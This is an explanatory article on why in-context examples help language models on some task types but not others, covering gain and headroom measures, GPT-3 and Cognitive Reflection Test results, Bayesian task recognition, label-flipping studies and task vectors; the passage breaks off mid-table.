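# Why one-shot examples help language models on some task types and not others

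## What an example in the prompt can tell a model, and how transfer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and developers train it on a very large body of writing. The text a user gives it to continue is called a prompt. A prompt can contain just a question, or it can put an example (also called a demonstration) before the question, which is a similar problem shown with its answer. A single example raises a model's accuracy from almost zero to about 50% on some problems, but makes no difference or lowers accuracy on others.

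The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested OpenAI's model GPT-3 under three conditions. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction in plain language and no example. One-shot prompting adds one example, and few-shot prompting adds several, typically 10 to 100 in these tests, which was as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. All three leave the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by retraining the model on thousands of solved problems. In-context learning means any change in a model's answers that comes from the prompt alone. The paper treats one-shot prompting as a separate condition because it resembles how people give each other tasks, such as when someone hiring workers online writes a description and adds one demonstration, as is common.

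Two of the word puzzles from the GPT-3 tests make the comparison concrete. In one puzzle, stray symbols sit between the letters of a word and the model has to recover the word. A prompt without an example could look like this:

```
Remove the inserted symbols and write the word.
p,l/a!n.e t =
```

With a same-type example, one that the same rule solves, it becomes:

```
Remove the inserted symbols and write the word.
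s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
p,l/a!n.e t =
```

The other puzzle rotates the letters of a word, so that its end comes first. Used here, it is a cross-type example:

```
Rotate the letters back into order and write the word.
lyinevitab = inevitably
Remove the inserted symbols and write the word.
p,l/a!n.e t =
```

The rotated word shows that the answer is one lowercase English word, written directly after an equals sign, but it doesn't help with the rule for stray symbols.

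### Four things an example can convey

Most obviously, an example shows a model the output format. GPT-3's results on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, seem to show this effect alone. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and all eight scored exactly zero without an example and between 48.6 and 50.3 percent with one. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the zeros probably mean that the models gave neither of the two permitted answers. One example fixed that, but the models still did no better than guessing.

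An example can also show a model which task the user wants, out of those it has already learned. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" open. A model trained on plenty of French can already translate "goodbye", so the pairs only have to show that French is wanted. An instruction can show this too, so the effect of an example depends heavily on whether the prompt also has an instruction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests that used bare pairs of input and answer, joined by an arrow, with no instruction. Across five categories of task, accuracy was between 7 and 14 percent without an example and between 42 and 73 percent with one. Gains of that size are unsurprising, because the prompt without an example doesn't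 show what the arrow means.

An example can show the model a new rule for getting from inputs to answers. Brown and colleagues designed their word puzzles to test this, because they thought such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in the training text. GPT-3 solved 8.3 percent of the stray-symbol puzzles with no example and 45.4 percent with one. Researchers dispute whether a model in such a case learns the rule or recognises something from training, and Brown and colleagues left the question open. An example can also show a rule that the model cannot carry out. When given words spelled backwards, GPT-3 recovered 0.09 percent of them with no example, 0.48 percent with one and 0.44 percent with a hundred.

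Finally, an example can show the solution procedure by including the working as well as the answer. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes its common form as a question, intermediate reasoning steps and an answer. A worked long division, unlike the quotient alone, shows how to get from the numbers to the result.

Most examples carry several of these messages at once, so a gain by itself rarely reveals its cause. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides an example into parts: the pairing of inputs with answers, the kind of text in the inputs, the set of possible answers, and the layout. This division suits experiments because an experimenter can change one part and leave the others alone. The parts do not match the four messages one to one. For instance, the set of possible answers gives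 information about both the format and which task the user means.

### Where one type ends and another begins

A problem's "type" can mean its topic, its format, or the rule that solves it. The question "What is 17 minus 14?" shares a topic with other arithmetic questions. It shares a format with "In what year was the Battle of Hastings?", since both have a short number for an answer. It shares a rule with a story about seventeen birds on a fence, fourteen of which fly away, because the same subtraction solves both. Strictly, a problem type is a set of problems that one rule or procedure solves, whatever their wording. Many experiments group problems by topic or format instead, because those are easier to see.

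How tasks are sorted into types can decide whether a result counts as transfer across types. If an example from a history quiz helps a model with a biology quiz, and both quizzes offer four lettered options, the transfer is across types when tasks are sorted by topic but within one type when they are sorted by format. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, where they tested examples from ten tasks on five others. The average benefit shrank when they kept only the five source tasks that shared neither topic nor format with any target. When they dropped two word-tagging tasks from those five, the benefit returned to nearly its original size or exceeded it. Much of the apparent drop from dissimilarity therefore came from two unusual tasks.

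### Gain, the transfer grid and headroom

Call the task that supplies the example the source, *i*, and the task under test the target, *j*. Let A stand for accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right. The gain from source to target is then

G(i,j) = A(j given i) − A(j with no example)

A gain below zero is called negative transfer and means that the example lowered accuracy on the target. To isolate the example's effect, the two prompts being compared should differ only in the example. G(i,j) depends on how examples are chosen from *i* as much as on *i* itself. For each test question, Chatterjee and colleagues picked a source example with a similar meaning. When they drew examples at random instead, accuracy fell to zero in several combinations.

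Working out the gain for every pair of tasks produces a grid, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The diagonal, where source and target coincide, holds same-type transfer, and everything off the diagonal is cross-type. Nothing forces the grid to be symmetric: task *i* may help with *j* while *j* does nothing for *i*. Brown and colleagues always took their examples from the task under test, so the GPT-3 results fill in the diagonal and leave the rest blank. For three of their word puzzles, in percentage points:

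| Example from | Tested on stray symbols | Tested on rotated letters | Tested on reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray symbols | +37.1 | no data | no data |
| Rotated letters | no data | +18.0 | no data |
| Reversed words | no data | no data | +0.4 |

Raw gains are hard to compare when the starting points differ. Headroom is the share of items that the model gets wrong without an example, and no gain can exceed it. Imagine one task on which an example raises accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, and another on which it raises accuracy from 94 to 99. The raw gains are 20 points and 5 points, so the first example looks four times as useful. But the first removed 20 of 50 errors in every hundred items and the second removed 5 of 6. Dividing by the headroom brings this out:

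share of headroom = G(i,j) / (1 − A(j with no example))

The result is 0.40 for the first task and 0.83 for the second.

This measure comes from physics education, where it is called normalized gain. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, gives the example of a class that averaged 44 percent before a course and 63 percent after it. The class gained 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agent skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and sometimes worked examples that a model can open while it works. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 23.2 points from its skills, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, gained 19.7. But GPT-5.5 started at 46.8 percent and DeepSeek at 26.9, so GPT-5.5 gained a larger share of its headroom, 37.0 percent against 31.8.

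The share has its own faults, which are worst when the starting score is high. A fall from 95 to 85 percent counts as −2.0, while an equal fall from 50 to 40 counts as −0.2. The formula divides by zero if the starting score is perfect. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of physics students, warns of both problems and treats normalized gain as one piece of data among several. The division also doesn't fully cancel the effect of the starting score. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) reports that earlier studies of physics classes found that starting scores biased the measure, but disagreed about the direction. It seems safest to report any gain alongside the model's accuracy without an example.

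Ceiling effects also distort the measurement. When a model already passes every test, its score can only stay the same or fall, as *SkillAudit* (2026) points out in its own tests of agent skills. Averaging over many such cases will make a useful example look ineffective or slightly harmful.

An accuracy figure can also hide a shift toward one answer. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could identify light verb constructions, such as "take a walk", where the noun carries most of the meaning. The prompt gave one positive and one negative example. With these examples, Llama 3.1 8B did well on phrases that were light verb constructions and badly on those that were not, while Qwen 2.5 did the reverse. An overall score combines both kinds of error, so it is worth reporting accuracy separately for positive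 and negative cases.

### What one example did for GPT-3

The GPT-3 results show how far the effect of one example can vary within a single model. These are for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | No example (%) | One example (%) | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | +22.7 | 98% |
| Stray symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | +37.1 | 40% |
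| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | +10.9 | 13% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | +3.7 | 10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | −0.8 | −4% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | −3.7 | −16% |

Addition and the stray-symbol puzzle rank differently depending on the measure. One example produced a larger raw gain on the puzzle, but it removed nearly all the errors on addition.

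LAMBADA is unusual in that GPT-3 and all seven smaller models did worse with one example than with none. The smallest model fell from 42.7 to 22.0 percent. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, and an example ought to help because nothing in the passage itself shows that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues put a blank at the end of each passage, followed by an arrow and the missing word. With fifteen such examples, GPT-3 reached 86.4 percent, ten points better than with none. Brown and colleagues suggested that models may need several examples before they recognise the pattern.

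"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that GPT-3 scored 3.7 points lower on LAMBADA with one example than with none. The example may have caused the drop, but the one-shot prompt also used a fill-in-the-blank format that the zero-shot prompt did not, so the comparison mixes the two effects. Separating them would take one more run, with the fill-in-the-blank format and no example.

GPT-3's other one-shot losses are weaker evidence. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, its score fell from 91 to 87 percent, a difference of four questions in a development set of 100. In two rounds of ANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it lost 2.6 and 1.5 points but scored about as well as random guessing throughout. The losses on HellaSwag, on the physical-reasoning test PIQA and on a set of school reading exercises were all one point or less. Any large table of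 gains will include some small losses that are noise. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) checked this for SkillsBench, which had reported that skills lowered scores on some tasks. In a reanalysis of 8,769 trials covering 83 tasks, 30 tasks showed a statistically significant gain and none showed a significant loss.

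## Same-type examples: why some problem types need one example and others thirty

One same-type example removed 98 percent of GPT-3's errors on two-digit addition but only 40 percent of its errors on the stray-symbol puzzle. The two tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to explain much. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) makes a closer comparison between three types of short word problem, each with its own simple rule. The problems come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure how often people give a quick wrong answer instead of working out the right one.

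In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, but many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The second type of problem is about machines that make widgets, and the third is about lily pads that spread over a lake. Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 50 new versions of each type, because the originals had probably appeared in the models' training text. They gave these to GPT-3-davinci-003, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Before each problem they placed between 0 and 49 others of the same type, with the correct answers.

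### How many examples each rule took

In one of the bat-and-ball problems, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, which is $1.40 minus $1. The correct answer is half that, 20 cents.

In one of the widget problems, seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets, and the model has to work out how long four people take to tailor four. The answer is still seven hours, though four is tempting, because each person spends seven hours on one jacket however many people are working.

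In one of the lily-pad problems, a patch of grass doubles in area every day and fills a garden in 12 days, so it fills half the garden on day 11, not day 6.

| Problem type | Rule | No examples | With examples | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widgets | Repeat the stated time | 2% | 92% after 2 | +90 | 92% |
| Lily pads | Subtract one from the total time | 12% | 92% after 7 | +80 | 91% |
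| Bat and ball | Subtract the price difference from the total, then halve | 0% | about 78% after 30 | +78 | 78% |

Hagendorff and colleagues linked this order to the arithmetic each rule requires. The widget rule involves none, the lily-pad rule takes one easy step, and the bat-and-ball rule takes two steps with numbers that change each time. The explanation is plausible, though three problem types are not many to test it on.

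Learning the answer format explains little of the gain on the bat-and-ball problems. Without examples, the model gave the tempting wrong answer to all 50 of them, so it was already answering with a price and subtracting correctly. It needed the examples to switch to a different rule. On the widget problems, 42 percent of the answers without examples were neither correct nor the tempting one, so the examples may also have made the question clearer.

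### Wrong rules that one example leaves open

A single solved problem fits many rules. Here are some wrong ones, with the answer that each gives to another problem of the same type:

| Solved example | Wrong rule that fits it | New problem | Answer from the wrong rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total $1.40, difference $1: $0.20 | Always answer $0.20 | Total $52, difference $50 | $0.20 | $1 |
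| | Divide the difference by 5 | | $10 | $1 |
| | Subtract $1.20 from the total | | $50.80 | $1 |
| Garden full in 12 days: 11 | Always answer 11 | Garden full in 30 days | 11 | 29 |
| | Halve the total and add 5 | | 20 | 29 |
| 7 people, 7 hours, 7 jackets; 4 people, 4 jackets: 7 | Always answer 7 | 5 machines, 5 minutes, 5 widgets; 100 machines, 100 widgets | 7 | 5 |
| | Give the larger number | | 100 | 5 |

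In principle, a second example can settle the bat-and-ball rule completely. Suppose the answer is always some fixed multiple *a* of the total plus some fixed multiple *b* of the difference. The two bat-and-ball problems in the table then give two equations:

1.40a + 1b = 0.20

52a + 50b = 1

The only solution is a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, which is the correct rule. GPT-3-davinci-003 took about thirty examples to reach 78 percent, so the number of examples reflects the model's limits as well as the complexity of the rule. The prompt didn't indicate that the rule had this form, and the model had to do both arithmetic steps without writing anything down.

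Writing out the working helped the model a lot on these problems. When Hagendorff and colleagues removed the examples and told the model to use algebra, it solved 42 percent of the bat-and-ball problems, 26 percent of the widget problems and 16 percent of the lily-pad problems. The bat-and-ball problems, which had needed the most examples, therefore gained the most from written working, although algebra does suit prices better than lily pads. Still, accuracy on the bat-and-ball problems may have risen slowly with more examples partly because doing two steps at once is hard, and not only because the rule is hard to find.

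Some wrong rules would have scored as well as the right one in this test. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), lists all the problems. In all 50 widget problems, the correct answer is also the larger number, the last number and the most frequent number in the question. Two smaller GPT-3 models, babbage and curie, got 44 and 42 percent of these problems right with no examples, which Hagendorff and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to repeat whichever number appeared most often. A score of 92 percent on such problems doesn't show that a model has worked out that the machines run side by side. The lily-pad problems all involve doubling and ask about a half, so subtracting one always works. It would fail if a problem asked when the grass covered a quarter of the garden, which happens two days before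 the end.

The bat-and-ball problems have a different weakness. Of the 50 problems, 44 share both of their numbers with at least one other problem in the set. Seven, for instance, have a total of $54 and a difference of $50. A model could solve such a problem by copying the answer from a matching example. If the thirty examples were drawn at random from the other 49 problems, about 73 percent of the test problems would have had a match in the prompt. The model got about 78 percent right. The two figures may be close by coincidence, but the experiment can't rule out copying.

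Hagendorff and colleagues did not test cross-type examples, so their results don't show whether a solved widget problem would help or hinder a model on a bat-and-ball problem. GPT-4 solved 96 percent of the problems without an example, so examples of any type could barely have improved its score.

The number of useful examples still varies among harder tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well language models detect illicit promotion, compared sorting into two classes with sorting into more. With two classes, most of the benefit came from the first 16 to 32 examples. With more classes, accuracy had not clearly leveled off even at 128. One likely reason is that each example shows only one class, so a prompt with few examples may leave some classes out.

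### Gains without a shared rule

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested 50 questions that contain a false assumption, which psychologists call semantic illusions. Examples are where on their bodies whales have their gills, and which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (the church is in Barcelona). They counted an answer as correct if it recognised the mistake. GPT-3-davinci-003 answered 18 percent of the questions correctly when given no examples and more than 64 percent when given ten or more.

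No formula connects these questions, and knowing that whales have no gills doesn't help with finding a church. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) thought the improvement especially impressive for this reason in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an early preprint that has since been withdrawn.

But the examples could have conveyed something simpler, that a question may contain a mistake and a good answer points it out. They didn't have to supply the facts. Whenever the model gave the tempting answer, the researchers checked that it had the relevant knowledge by asking a separate question, such as where the Sagrada Família is. An instruction also gave most of the benefit of the examples. When the researchers told the model to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, it scored 54 percent with no examples, about five questions short of its score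 with ten.

Every question in the set had a false assumption, so a model could also have done well by treating all questions as faulty. Including some ordinary questions would have shown whether the examples had led the model to check assumptions or just to object.

### When the first example also names the task

A Cognitive Reflection Test problem states its own question, so the examples don't have to show what the task is. In the arrow prompts from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, which had no instruction, they did. These are the results for each family of tasks with Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters:

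| Task family | Typical pair | No example (%) | One example (%) | Two examples (%) | Gain from the first | Gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | France → Paris | 6.6 | 61.8 | 70.3 | +55 | +9 |
| Algorithmic | a → b | 14.1 | 72.8 | 82.1 | +59 | +9 |
| Translation | hello → bonjour | 8.6 | 43.3 | 60.8 | +35 | +18 |
| Linguistic | go → went | 12.5 | 57.1 | 81.2 | +45 | +24 |
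| Two-way (bijection) | a → A, B → b | 10.3 | 41.9 | 50.8 | +32 | +9 |

The first example helped far more than the second in every family, probably because it also showed which task was intended. Without an example, "France →" could be completed with Paris, French or Europe.

The second example helped most with the linguistic tasks, perhaps because one pair of words often fits two of these tasks. "Walk → walked" could show either the past tense or the past participle, and the tests included both. The two forms differ only for irregular verbs such as "go", which becomes "went" or "gone".

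The two-way tasks mix a mapping with its reverse, so that lowercase letters become uppercase and uppercase letters become lowercase. One example can show only one direction, so "a → A" doesn't show that "D" should become "d". A model that always followed the direction it was shown would be right about half the time, which is not far from the scores in the table.

More examples don't always solve this problem. With ten examples, the smaller model Llama-7B translated words from English to French with 83 percent accuracy and from French to English with 82 percent. When the prompt mixed the two directions, its accuracy fell to 54 percent. On the letter-case version, it scored 100 percent in each direction and on the mixture.

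A more precise instruction can replace more examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many for a simple statistical task defined by a hidden list of *d* numbers. Each example gives *d* inputs and one output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus random noise. A description gives an estimate of the hidden numbers. The description's value is the number of extra examples that would reduce the prediction error by the same amount.

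When little else is known about the task, a reliable description is worth about *c* + *d* + 1 examples to an ideal predictor, where *c* measures the description's precision and *d* is how many hidden numbers the task has. With five hidden numbers and a precision of 100, that is about 106 examples. A description of only three of the five numbers was worth just 3.2 examples, because it left the other two unknown. A full description with a one-in-ten chance of belonging to another task was worth fewer than five, however precise it was. When they answered without reasoning first, all the language models tested made far less use of very precise descriptions than an ideal predictor would.

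### The same number of examples, chosen differently

Two prompts with the same number of correct examples can differ in how much they reveal about the rule. Some experiments account for this by averaging over several sets of examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), for instance, used ten sets for each number of examples from 1 to 32. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) instead studied the choice of examples itself.

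The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules, because each city is both the capital and the largest city of its country. For the United States, the capital rule gives Washington, while the largest-city rule gives New York. Adding "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rules out the capital rule, since neither city is a capital.

In one test, the model had to name the sport that the researchers had assigned to a country. In another, it had to name a person connected with a company, such as its founder. For each task, Tong and colleagues collected ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, and ten identifying pairs, which pointed more clearly to one rule. The test questions and the layout of the prompt stayed the same. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, accuracy was as follows:

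| Number of examples | Sports, ambiguous (%) | Sports, identifying (%) | People, ambiguous (%) | People, identifying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 | 71.3 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 84.5 |

On the sports task, two identifying examples were more useful than eight ambiguous ones. Going from two to eight ambiguous examples did not improve accuracy, while the same increase in identifying examples raised it by 18 points. On the people task, accuracy fell with eight examples of either kind, but it was still about 20 points higher with identifying examples than with ambiguous ones.

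With only ten pairs of each kind, the results may depend on the particular countries and companies. The identifying pairs may also have resembled the test answers more closely. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they could calculate exactly how much each example revealed. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 16, with totals above 16 wrapping round to 0. The other possible rules were subtraction and multiplication. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three rules, but "2 and 5 give 7" fits only addition, because subtraction gives 14 after wrapping round and multiplication gives 10.

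The experiment included some noise, so that each example showed the correct result with a probability of 0.95 and each of the 16 other results with a probability of 0.05/16. The strength of an example as evidence is the ratio between its probability under the true rule and its probability under a rival. For "2 and 5 give 7", this is

0.95 / (0.05/16) = 304

The example "0 and 0 give 0" has a ratio of 1. Ratios multiply across examples, so a hundred copies of this ambiguous example still leave the three rules equally likely.

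An ideal predictor that saw one identifying example left an average of 4 percent of the probability on the two wrong rules. Small neural networks that Tong and colleagues trained on these tasks did much worse, with an error of 50 percent after one identifying example, 6 percent after eight and 0.3 percent after 64. When only a quarter of the examples were identifying, the error was 66 percent after one example and 45 percent after eight.

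## Recognising a known task versus learning a new one

A single example pair such as "Japan → Tokyo" raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on factual pairs by 55 points, even though it contains very little information. The usual explanation is that the model can already name capitals, and the example shows it that the user wants a capital rather than teaching it anything new. Xie and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in 2022. As Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, a model learns all the relevant tasks during training, then uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task it is facing.

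### How one example changes the odds

In this account, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* after seeing examples *D* is a weighted sum over all the tasks *h* that it knows:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | D), summed over tasks h

The first factor is the probability of the answer if the task is *h*. The second is the probability that the task is *h*, given the examples. It equals the task's probability before any examples (its prior) times the probability of the examples' answers under that task, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to 1.

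Suppose a model knows two tasks that could explain the prompt "France →". One is naming the capital, with a prior of 0.2, and the other is naming the main language, with a prior of 0.8. If the task is capitals, the model names the right capital with probability 0.9. If the task is languages, it does so by mistake with probability 0.01. The example "Japan → Tokyo" then gives

capitals: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

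languages: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

After rescaling, the probability of the capitals task is 0.18 / 0.188, or about 96 percent.

| Examples | Probability that the task is capitals | Probability of answering "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 90% |

The first example adds 67 points and the second adds 4, a steeper drop-off than in Pythia's results. The examples change only the second factor in the formula. The model's skill at naming capitals stays at 0.9, so no number of examples can raise its accuracy above 90 percent. GPT-3's failure on reversed words, even after a hundred examples, looks like an extreme case of this limit.

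Suppose the task is an unfamiliar one, naming the capital of the next country in alphabetical order. An example is "Japan → Amman", because Jordan follows Japan. Suppose also that this task has a prior probability of one in a million, and that it produces each example's answer with probability 0.9, while the two familiar tasks produce it by mistake with probability 0.001. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the unfamiliar task by 900. Its probability is 0.09 percent after one example, 45 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three. If its prior were exactly zero, its probability would stay at zero after any number of examples.

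### Random, abstract and flipped labels

If an example only has to identify the task, it might work even when its answer is wrong. Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 with six language models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They kept the inputs of the 16 examples but gave each one a random label, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points with most models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly from the inputs.

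The Bayesian account easily explains this result. Suppose someone labelling reviews picks the wrong label 5 percent of the time, while someone translating "A great film" writes "negative" once in 100,000 cases. Even with the wrong label, the example is then 5,000 times as likely under review labelling as under translation.

The evidence was weaker than it looked, though. On many of the classification datasets, some of the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so incorrect labels could not lower their accuracy much. Most of the experiments also used models with no more than 13 billion parameters.

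Pan and colleagues repeated the test with a wider range of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and separated two abilities. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but ignores which label goes with which input, so shuffling the labels would make no difference. Task learning uses the pairing to acquire a mapping that the model did not have before. To tell the two apart, they compared three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets:

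| Labels in the examples | Label for a good review | What the model can use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning | Best overall |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition | Better than guessing at every size, but no better with larger models or more examples |
| Abstract | a number, such as 0 or 1, with its meaning fixed within the prompt | Learning | Poor in small models, rising with model size and number of examples |

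Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples with random labels, beat guessing by about 10 points. Given 16 examples with abstract labels, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well as with correct labels. Abstract labels were harder for the models to use when judging whether one sentence follows from another than when judging sentiment.

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models examples that contradicted what they had learned in training. They reversed every label, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with reversed ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was mostly following the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 models fell only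 to about the level of guessing, and the smaller models in other families hardly changed.

GPT-3's result does not fit the Bayesian formula well. If labellers make mistakes 5 percent of the time, each reversed example favours the reversed rule by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05), so five examples would overcome a prior of one in a million. GPT-3 was given 32 and still did not follow the reversed rule. Either its prior for reversed labels was extremely low, or it did not combine the evidence as the formula requires.

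Later work found that the model size needed to learn reversed labels from examples is not fixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 percent after eight correct examples and 47.4 percent after eight reversed ones. The second score is roughly where the far larger GPT-3 ended up, but Llama reached it with fewer examples. A single reversed example lowered sentiment accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the meanings of labels, partly because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which no answer can do.

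The other finding concerns abstract labels. Sorting reviews by sentiment is a familiar task, and calling the two groups 0 and 1 changes only their names. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can succeed by finding a similar review in the prompt and reusing its label. They trained small models on an artificial version of this problem. The model trained on the widest range of labels could also handle labels it had never seen, but only when the rule for sorting the inputs belonged to a family of rules it had been trained on. Pan and colleagues had acknowledged that success with abstract labels might be an advanced form of task recognition.

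Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on a classification rule that could not have been in its training data, a random formula that sorted words into ten classes. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10 percent expected from guessing. However, the test was very hard because the model represents each word as 4,096 numbers, and the formula had a separate weight for each number and class. Even the longest prompts, with a context length of about 1,000, held too little information for any learner to determine most of those weights.

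### Moving a task from one prompt to another

If examples select a task, the selection should leave a trace inside the model. Researchers have found one that they can move from one prompt to another, called a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the procedure:

1. Give the model a prompt with examples, such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →".
2. At a chosen layer, partway through the model's computation, save the list of numbers that represents the last arrow.
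3. Give the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "big →", and insert the saved numbers at the arrow in the same layer.

The model then tends to give the opposite of "big", though the new prompt never asks for opposites. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a common variant in which researchers average the numbers over many prompts for the same task and add the result to the model's own numbers. Inserting task vectors into Llama-13B raised its average accuracy on prompts without examples from 10 to 72 percent across the five task families already described. The test words did not appear in the original examples, so the vector must contain some information about the task itself.

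Task vectors did worst on the two-way tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* explains why with a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In this version, a task vector acts like one blended example. Its input *a* is a weighted mix of all the inputs in the prompt, and its output *b* is the same mix of the outputs. The prediction for a new input *x* is proportional to

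b (a · x)

Here *a* · *x* is a single number that measures how well *x* matches *a*, so the prediction is always a multiple of *b*. A two-way task has to turn *x* into *y* and also *y* into *x*, so both would have to be multiples of *b*. The only possibilities are then *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*.

The first possibility corresponds to copying the input and the second, loosely, to giving its opposite. Llama-7B's results fit this prediction. With task vectors, it scored 98 percent on copying letters and 73 percent on antonyms. It scored 91 percent on changing letters to uppercase and 99 percent on changing them to lowercase, but only 55 percent when a prompt mixed the two directions. On the mixture, it could find the right letter but was little better than chance at choosing the case. With ten ordinary examples, it had scored perfectly on the same mixture. The proof covers only the simplified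 transformer, but the tests suggest that examples can convey more than a single task vector can.

### Removing the parts that recognise and the parts that learn

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for recognition and learning in different parts of a model. They examined attention heads, which are small units that bring information from earlier words to the current position. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. They scored each head for recognition and for learning. A recognition head pushes the model towards the set of permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while a learning head pushes it towards the correct label and away from the others.

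They then disabled the top 3 percent of each kind, about 30 heads, and tested the model on seven classification datasets with eight examples in the prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent, which limited accuracy to at most that level. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 points but the share of permitted labels fell by only about 10, so the model still usually answered with a permitted label but more often chose the wrong one.

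Scrambling the letters of the example texts left nothing to learn about which texts go with which labels. Disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference, but disabling the recognition heads was still very damaging.

Yang and colleagues also took the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples and inserted it into prompts without any, much as with a task vector. This raised accuracy to about the level that examples gave. Inserting the output of the learning heads helped less, except in a test that asked for short positive or negative film reviews. There it helped more, probably because that task has no short list of permitted answers.

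"Recognition" is narrower in this study than in the Bayesian account: it means identifying the set of permitted labels, which is close to learning the answer format. A model could do that without knowing whether the task is to judge a review's sentiment or its length. The experiment is good evidence that different heads handle identifying the label set and choosing a label from it, but weaker evidence that models keep a list of known tasks and pick one. Still, the recognition heads overlapped more across the seven datasets than the learning heads did. If part of an example's effect carries over to a different problem type, identifying the label set is a likely candidate.

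### Examples for a model with a known education

Experiments on ordinary language models share a difficulty, which is that nobody knows exactly what was in the training text. A rule that looks new may have appeared there thousands of times. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, dealt with this by training a model with 5 billion parameters on text that they had filtered to match American schooling from kindergarten to fifth grade. They removed later material such as algebra, along with its vocabulary. They then gave the model maths problems from both sides of the fifth-grade boundary, with three worked examples or none:

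| Form of the three examples | Up to fifth grade (%) | Beyond fifth grade (%) | Average length of the model's answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
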